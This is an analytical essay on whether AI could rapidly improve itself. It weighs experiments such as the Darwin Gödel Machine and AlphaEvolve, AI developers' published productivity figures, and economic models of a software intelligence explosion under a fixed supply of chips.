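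The gains would compound only if Claude sped up its own training and each resulting Claude found another speed-up of similar value. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains leading models, so any large gain would have to come from training methods that need less computation.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can find better training methods. It asked a team of Claude agents to work on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly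 to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### Research without a score

All of these systems were trying to raise a measurable score. Much of AI research has no such score, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would do without one. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and rented graphics chips. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

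Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote up their results with almost no human help. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research itself went wrong. One agent had to design a detector that warns when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from. It considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The expert reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept rejecting the agent's drafts, for many of the reasons the human reviewer later gave, but the agent added caveats instead of starting again. It finished with 59% of its model budget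 unspent.

A rerun of this question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold went much the same way, except that this agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days. After early trial runs, the team also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. Claude made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine could discard bad edits to its scaffold because it had a benchmark to test them on, but here a single test took days and experts had to grade the result.

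Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Results in this field go out of date quickly, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that automated AI research may not need this kind of skill. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, which suits Claude well. But in measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, two large changes supplied nearly all of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023. An AI that can only make incremental improvements might still speed up research a good deal, but it would have to wait for people to come up with the most important ideas.

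### Has any system kept improving itself?

In the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI architecture has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. He adds that every experiment designed to test the idea has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off.

Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, released six months earlier, show that the second half of this is wrong. The system was still improving late in its run. Its 56th round produced an agent that scored worse than its parent, but a later descendant of that agent outscored every earlier agent. The gain from 20% to 50% isn't modest either.

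The first half is much better supported. The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress depended on a benchmark and a search procedure that people had written, and it ended up performing about as well as a good human design. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement, although it has more to gain than most from saying otherwise.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it also gets better at improving itself. They think no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. They also cite studies in which models revising their own answers without outside feedback stopped improving after a few rounds or got worse.

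The hyperagent that transferred its improvement skills to a new subject is a partial counterexample, though it is a research prototype and the effect was limited to a few benchmarks. The point about feedback is harder to answer because the successful loops all had a reliable outside score. The agents in the Kirgis experiments had to rely on their own judgement and that of AI reviewers, and they did badly.

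These experiments also provide little evidence against a fast takeoff. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so even a system whose improvements were compounding would appear to level off near the top. And none of the experiments tested a loop in which a model rewrites its own training code and the newly trained model does the next rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later because training a new model takes so much computation.

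## What AI developers report from their own research

AI developers already use AI-written code in the systems that build their models, and they publish figures about it. Some figures measure the share of code written by AI, some measure how quickly research produces results, and others measure hardware efficiency, or how much developers get from the same chips. A company could have AI write all its code and gain no efficiency if that code did exactly what its engineers' code would have done.

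A fast takeoff on existing chips requires large efficiency gains. The best-documented gains found by an AI come from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that it edits whatever program the user gives it. The user marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a test that returns a score. The starting program can be very poor as long as it runs.

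AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt with a few others that did well, along with all their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a piece of the old code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, tests the new program, stores it with its score and starts again. Tests can begin with small, easy cases, so that bad programs fail before they use much computing power.

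The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer, better ones. When the team tested it with parts switched off, it did worse when every prompt started from the same original program, and also when one small model replaced the mixture. A better Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve, which could in turn help train the next Gemini.

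Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve needs automatic scoring, and people can take a long time to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid answers.

### From one kernel to a whole training run

Training Gemini involves multiplying huge tables of numbers. The kernel that does this splits the tables into blocks, as one of the faster programs in Leiserson's example did, and the best block size depends on the shape of the tables and the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the block size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real TPUs, using half of the table shapes collected from Google's own work. The team kept the other half to check that the new rule worked on shapes it had not been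 tuned for.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the difference. Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part took. If the part takes up a fraction f of the job's time and becomes s times as fast, the job takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time. Here s is 1.23, so the kernel's own time fell by about 19%. For that saving to equal 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of it. Doubling the kernel's speed would have saved 2.7% of the run, and eliminating its running time would have saved only 5.3%.

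On a training run that cost $200 million, a 1% saving would be worth $2 million. But by the standard estimate, software efficiency triples every year, so the field gains 1% about every three days. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% savings. The feedback is also weak, because even if a 1% saving in training made AlphaEvolve's next discovery 1% bigger, that discovery would save 1.01% instead of 1%.

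Novikov and colleagues write that the project also cut the time engineers need to tune such a kernel from several months to days. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

### Scheduling, circuits and other code

An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processor cores are free, so those cores go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores each available machine for each waiting job:

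score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. If a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. Borg would favour that machine over one with 40 cores and 20 gigabytes free, which scores about −9 because the job would leave it with 36 free cores but only 4 gigabytes of free memory.

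Google tried the formula in a simulator, then installed it across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This gain came without changing the machines, though it's unclear how much of the recovered capacity helps to train AI.

AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from the description of an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and TPU designers checked the change. This result is less impressive because the standard tools that turn such descriptions into circuits independently made the same simplification. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

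AlphaEvolve also edited code that a compiler had already optimised, making one kernel for running trained models 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Gains like these let a company run more copies of a model on the same chips, but they don't shorten training. AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. It probably didn't speed up either training or running models, because neural networks mostly use real numbers and a complex multiplication generally takes at least three real ones.

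A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean said Google built a counterintuitive circuit design from AlphaEvolve directly into the next generation of chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. Google didn't give an efficiency figure for either result or a new figure for Gemini's training time.

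Some of Google's customers have reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made the training and use of one kind of model about four times as fast. Google announced AlphaEvolve as a product for a limited group of customers in 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026. It therefore has an interest in publicising these cases, but the results are plausible because few companies have tuned their training code as thoroughly as Google has.

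Meta has a similar system for writing kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made Meta's production kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut their development time from weeks to hours. Amdahl's law also limits how much these gains speed up a whole job.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more figures about its own research than most developers have about theirs. The last row below comes from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, and the other rows come from its June report.

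| What Anthropic measured | Result | Who did the measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic, from its code records |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, from its code records |
| Output with AI compared with output without it | About 4 times (median), March 2026 | 130 research staff, estimating their own output |
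| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models |

The 80% is a share of lines merged into production, meaning lines added to the shared version of the code that a company works from. Anthropic says its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

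If, as the first two rows show, engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and just under 20% of it isn't credited to Claude, the uncredited code alone is about 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing that much more than before, so the uncredited code probably includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's lines that Anthropic failed to trace.

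None of this measures progress in AI. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality. The company expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. It also cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

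Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't speed up the development of Anthropic's next model by four years.

The September index comes closer to measuring research itself. Claude "leads" work that reaches the level Anthropic labels AL4, where people still supervise. The share of work reaching that level rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is remarkable even allowing for Anthropic's use of its own models to make the ratings. But if the 26% is a share of working time and Claude's part now takes no time, research becomes only 1.35 times as fast, provided the rest takes as long as before. To double the speed of research, people would also have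 to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next, which is much of what remains. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the two choices. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

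### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

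Help Net Security reported the same month that the agents had needed a person to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. That performance fits OpenAI's definition only if "human direction" includes a fair amount of help. An intern who needs that help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher has to stay available.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models have been getting better at other things without getting much better at the work its researchers do. Naam is independent of OpenAI, but he relied on the company's own data.

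### Why progress hasn't doubled

Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI in its own work, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. A sustained doubling would mean consistently making a year's progress every six months, so AI could make research 1.5 times as fast and still fall short of it.

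A simple example shows how AI can write most of the code without doubling progress. Suppose a research project takes ten days:

| Step | Before AI | With AI writing the code | With more code to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3 days | 0.4 days | 0.4 days |
| Reviewing code | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting them | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Running experiments on the chips | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
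| Total | 10 days | 7.4 days | 8.4 days |

In the middle column, AI writes all of the code eight times as fast as people did, and the project goes about 1.4 times as fast. If the extra code takes twice as long to review, the speedup falls to about 1.2 times. Even if the human work took no time, five days of experiments would remain, and the project would go only twice as fast.

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now also has Claude check every change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

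Researchers can work on other projects while an experiment runs, but if the chips are already busy, extra projects just make the queue longer. To get more progress from the same chips, AI would have to choose better experiments or run them with less computation.

The doubling test is also limited because nobody knows how fast progress would have been without AI. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a lot of the work needed just to keep progress steady.

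Outsiders can make a rough check with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the index's faster trend to early 2024. That was about a year before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, so AI-written code can hardly have started the faster trend. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the leading score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend of 14 or 15. If the index measures progress evenly, a doubling of the pace should have produced nearly 30 points a year.

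Todd concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress. He also looks at the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. He thinks the price might be rising, though growing demand for AI products could also raise it.

Better evidence would have to come from the developers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their companies, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without those figures, the paper's rough estimate of how much AI raises research productivity relies on the gains that engineers report.

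In late October 2026, Tadepalli was still complaining in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each leading developer reports different statistics, and that it's unclear whether they are the ones that matter most for forecasting. OpenAI itself had warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

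## Economic models of software improvement with a fixed supply of chips

The limits on chips don't show whether software alone could produce a fast takeoff, so economists and AI forecasters have built models that hold the supply of chips fixed and let only the software improve. Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress. In it, adding researchers speeds up progress, but new ideas get harder to find.

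### The simplest model

Suppose AI does all the software research, using a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the AI makes the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of work each doubling needs.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double once.

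When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. When r is 0.5, the work quadruples while the number of AI researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work and 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster only if r is above 1.

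If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these times:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 58 months | 214 months |
| 1 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With an r of 0.7 this takes almost 18 years, and with an r of 1.2 it takes about two. The AI keeps improving its software in both cases, but the doublings get faster only when r is 1.2.

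When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. At an r of 1.2 the total is 37 months, after which software would be infinitely efficient. Nobody expects that to happen. The simple model gives this result because it has no limit on how efficient software can get.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff, which gives an r of 1.07.

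Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made the argument that most later work builds on. They put the doubling time of language-model efficiency at about six months, splitting the difference between estimates for training models and for running them. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so r was probably above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a central value of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI getting smarter as well as more numerous. Ege Erdil and colleagues made an estimate from computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made several from different fields of AI. Tadepalli's paper collects them all:

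| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

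Most of these ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would accelerate.

The estimates also depend on measurements of software progress, which disagree widely. If staff grow 2.4-fold a year, the standard estimate of a threefold yearly efficiency gain implies an r of about 1.3, Ho's later best guess of tenfold implies 2.7, and the 1.57-fold gain that Patel and Han measured on small models implies 0.5.

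Research effort is hard to measure too. Some estimates count published papers and others count a company's employees, but people who build language models also borrow ideas from computer vision and universities. If the uncounted effort has grown more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimates.

The most serious problem is that AI companies were also buying many more chips for experiments during the years these estimates cover. Crediting all the progress to people makes r look higher than it would be if the supply of chips were fixed. Suppose people account for a third of research effort and computing power for two-thirds, in the sense that doubling the researchers alone multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. With fixed chips, r would then be a third of its measured value. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.63, and progress would slow instead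 of accelerating.

All of these models also extrapolate far beyond the data, from a research workforce that grows 2.4-fold a year to one that grows a thousandfold when a company switches on its AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill concluded in November 2025 that the debate needs experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover.

### Forethought's simulations

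An r of 1.2 doesn't produce a fast takeoff if the first doubling takes four months. The speed of takeoff also depends on how much faster research goes as soon as AI takes it over.

Forethought imagines an AI company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. It assumes that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. The speed-up is far smaller than the increase in labour because the company would have no more chips for experiments than before. The estimate rests mostly on guesses by people in the field. For example, five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it converts that average to a tenfold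 speed-up in software.

Forethought also assumes that software efficiency currently doubles every three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut this to 11 days. If the simple model starts at that pace, ten doublings take about ten weeks at an r of 1.2 and 20 months at an r of 0.7. Even at 0.7, the first year would bring eight doublings, twice as many as at the current pace. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even if r is below 1, but it soon slows.

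The full simulation adds a limit on software, somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can do all the research. Each doubling lowers r slightly, until it reaches zero at the limit. Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values and got these probabilities:

| Progress from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
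| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth here means a year of recent AI progress from chips and software combined. Software supplies about half of that, so it would have to make six years of its usual gains to deliver three years' worth. Three years is roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If AI made that much progress after matching the best human researchers, Forethought expects it would be far better than people in many fields.

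These are probabilities of what happens after AI can do all AI research, assuming no company pauses to check whether its new models are safe. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. But it thinks progress over a year is unlikely to be 30 times as fast as usual unless somebody discovers a very different kind of AI. That much progress would take about 30 orders of magnitude of software gains, far more than Forethought's highest estimate of what is possible.

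### When researchers have to wait for experiments

The eightfold speed-up depends on a guess about how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The two inputs are substitutes, with σ above 1, if AI researchers can make up for missing experiments by planning better ones, and complements, with σ below 1, if their ideas are of little use until they can test them. With complements, adding more of one input can't raise output above a ceiling set by the other.

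Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for research and L is the research labour. All three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ.

Davidson sets ρ to −0.2, keeps K at 1 and lets L grow without limit. L^(−0.2) then shrinks towards zero, which leaves Y = (½)^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of perfect researchers would make software improve at most 32 times as fast as today.

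The ceiling changes a lot with ρ, as does the pace with a thousand times as much labour:

| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 0 | 32× | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, they argued, a software takeoff would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. At the ceiling of 32 times the usual pace, software would make a month's usual progress every day. But near that ceiling, extra researchers add almost nothing while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down.

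Davidson gives several reasons to think ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in a factory. The manufacturing data cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and they show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

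His best argument is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality, so neither input is really fixed. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality. If every experiment has to be nearly as big as the company's largest training run, better software doesn't let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments.

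Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year without new hardware. Aschenbrenner presents this gain as a reasonable expectation.

The ceiling of 32 also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power, which Davidson sets equal. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at the same ρ is 1.5^5, or about 7.6. That weighting may be more realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, so with these weights he would need a ρ closer to zero.

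### What AI companies' spending shows

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how research compute per employee changed as computing power got cheaper relative to wages.

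Suppose the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 1, companies use twice as much compute per employee, so they divide their spending as before. If σ is higher, they shift their spending towards compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means companies would use about six times as much compute per employee. By this estimate, computing power and researchers are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a software takeoff.

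Another estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A useful experiment may have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown enormously. If computing power halves in price while the biggest runs grow tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. The price of such experiments has risen faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them instead of replacing them with cheaper researchers, which suggests that researchers are of little use without them. This method gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

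So the same companies' records suggest that chips are either hardly a bottleneck or a complete one, depending on whether the scarce input is computing power or large experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if each improvement makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion. They find this fairly implausible.

I wouldn't rely much on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes, as they acknowledge, that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of its research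 and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but if the ratio changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

### Waiting for the next model

The simple model also treats every improvement as available at once. In practice, many of them have to wait for a training run.

Cannell's estimate of this wait, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, assumed that training a human-level AI takes at most 10^26 FLOP. Forethought's example is an AI that can do all AI research and takes 10^28 FLOP to train. At full rated speed, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 could do that much computation in a week. A single company with 1.3 million of them, about a third of the combined total at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, would need 89 days at full speed, or over seven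 months at a more realistic 40% of that speed. During training, the company would have no chips left for experiments or for running its AI researchers.

Better software can shorten retraining. If the AI finds a training method that is ten times as efficient, the company could retrain an equally good model in 9 days instead of 89. It could also train for the full 89 days and get a much better model, or split the gain between speed and quality. Forethought tested a version of its simulation that uses part of the software progress to speed up training, and its main conclusions held.

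Some gains, such as those from a better scaffold or a little more training, don't need a new model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which one such technique often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. Gains this large would matter a lot if the AI could keep finding them. But the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could edit only the scaffold, had only matched a good human design when its run ended.

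In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much the wait slows an explosion. His central quantity compares how strongly an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how quickly research gets harder. Like Yudkowsky's k, it has a threshold at 1. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can't grow by more than this factor per cycle. If the factor is 1.5, the effect can double every five months at best with three-month cycles, or every 12 days with one-week cycles.

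In Burtsev's model, more chips or more staff can speed up progress without pushing the factor above 1, so fast progress isn't evidence of an explosion. The factor can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder, which would end the explosion.

Improvements that spread between companies also count toward an explosion. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to an average of 0.7 more there and 0.4 more at a rival, and the rival's improvements have the same effect in the other direction. Neither company could sustain an explosion alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to 1.1 others in total. Hanson had something close to this in mind when he expected many AI projects to advance together.

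### Which kinds of growth explode

Economists usually model self-improvement with the equation dy/dt = y^a, where growth is exponential when a = 1 and explosive when a > 1. In the simple model, a = 2 − 1/r, so when r is 1.2, a is about 1.17.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this equation leaves out a case between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If dy/dt = y log y, growth is faster than any exponential, but y never reaches infinity. Instead, the logarithm of y grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, y goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

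A growth law reaches infinity in finite time if the times taken by an infinite series of small gains add up to a finite total. This can't happen if every cycle of the feedback loop takes the same time. With a new generation of AI every three months, for example, y is still finite after two years, because there have been only eight generations, however large each jump is. The time per generation has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

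An AI that became a thousand times as capable in eight generations would be alarming even if its capability never became infinite. The result matters because it shows that the acceleration has to come from shorter generations. According to the paper, faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. An explosion that relies on full training runs would reach that point much sooner than one that relies on quick edits.

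### How strong the loop is now

The models so far mostly assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research.

In economic models of software improvement, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes software more efficient. The models measure each link in this loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates without outside help if the product is above 1. In the simple model, a 1% gain in efficiency always adds 1% to research effort, so the product equals r, the elasticity of software efficiency with respect to research effort. While people still do part of the research, the same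 gain may add less than 1%.

In a rough test, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since programming agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

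The leading score has recently risen by about 16 points a year. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%, they would become about four times as productive each year, and at 15% a point, about nine times. Even a fourfold yearly gain looks high, since the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 covered all the AI help they had received up to then. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is further from the threshold than it would be at 9% a point.

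Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and then gets stuck on the rest. Amdahl's law limits the total gain here too, though observers could easily mistake the first gains for the start of an explosion. If AI can improve only half of a training run, making that half ten times as efficient cuts the run's total compute by 45%, and further improvements to that half can never bring the cut above 50%.

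AI could also get much better at making software efficient without getting much better at anything else, because computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a business plan or a new drug works. Progress in software efficiency might then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli also points out that most of these models assume enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

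His own model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do limit research output. If AI can do half of the tasks and has unlimited labour for them, people can all move to the other half, which doubles the effort there, and very good work on the automated tasks partly compensates for less work on the rest. Even so, with the elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, research output can rise only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370-fold. Research can keep accelerating only if AI keeps learning to do more of the tasks.

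If only capability improves, the AI can do a wider range of tasks but supplies no more labour. Suppose the chips can do the work of 100 researchers and the company employs another 100. The company can't get more than 200 researchers' worth of work, however it divides the tasks between them.

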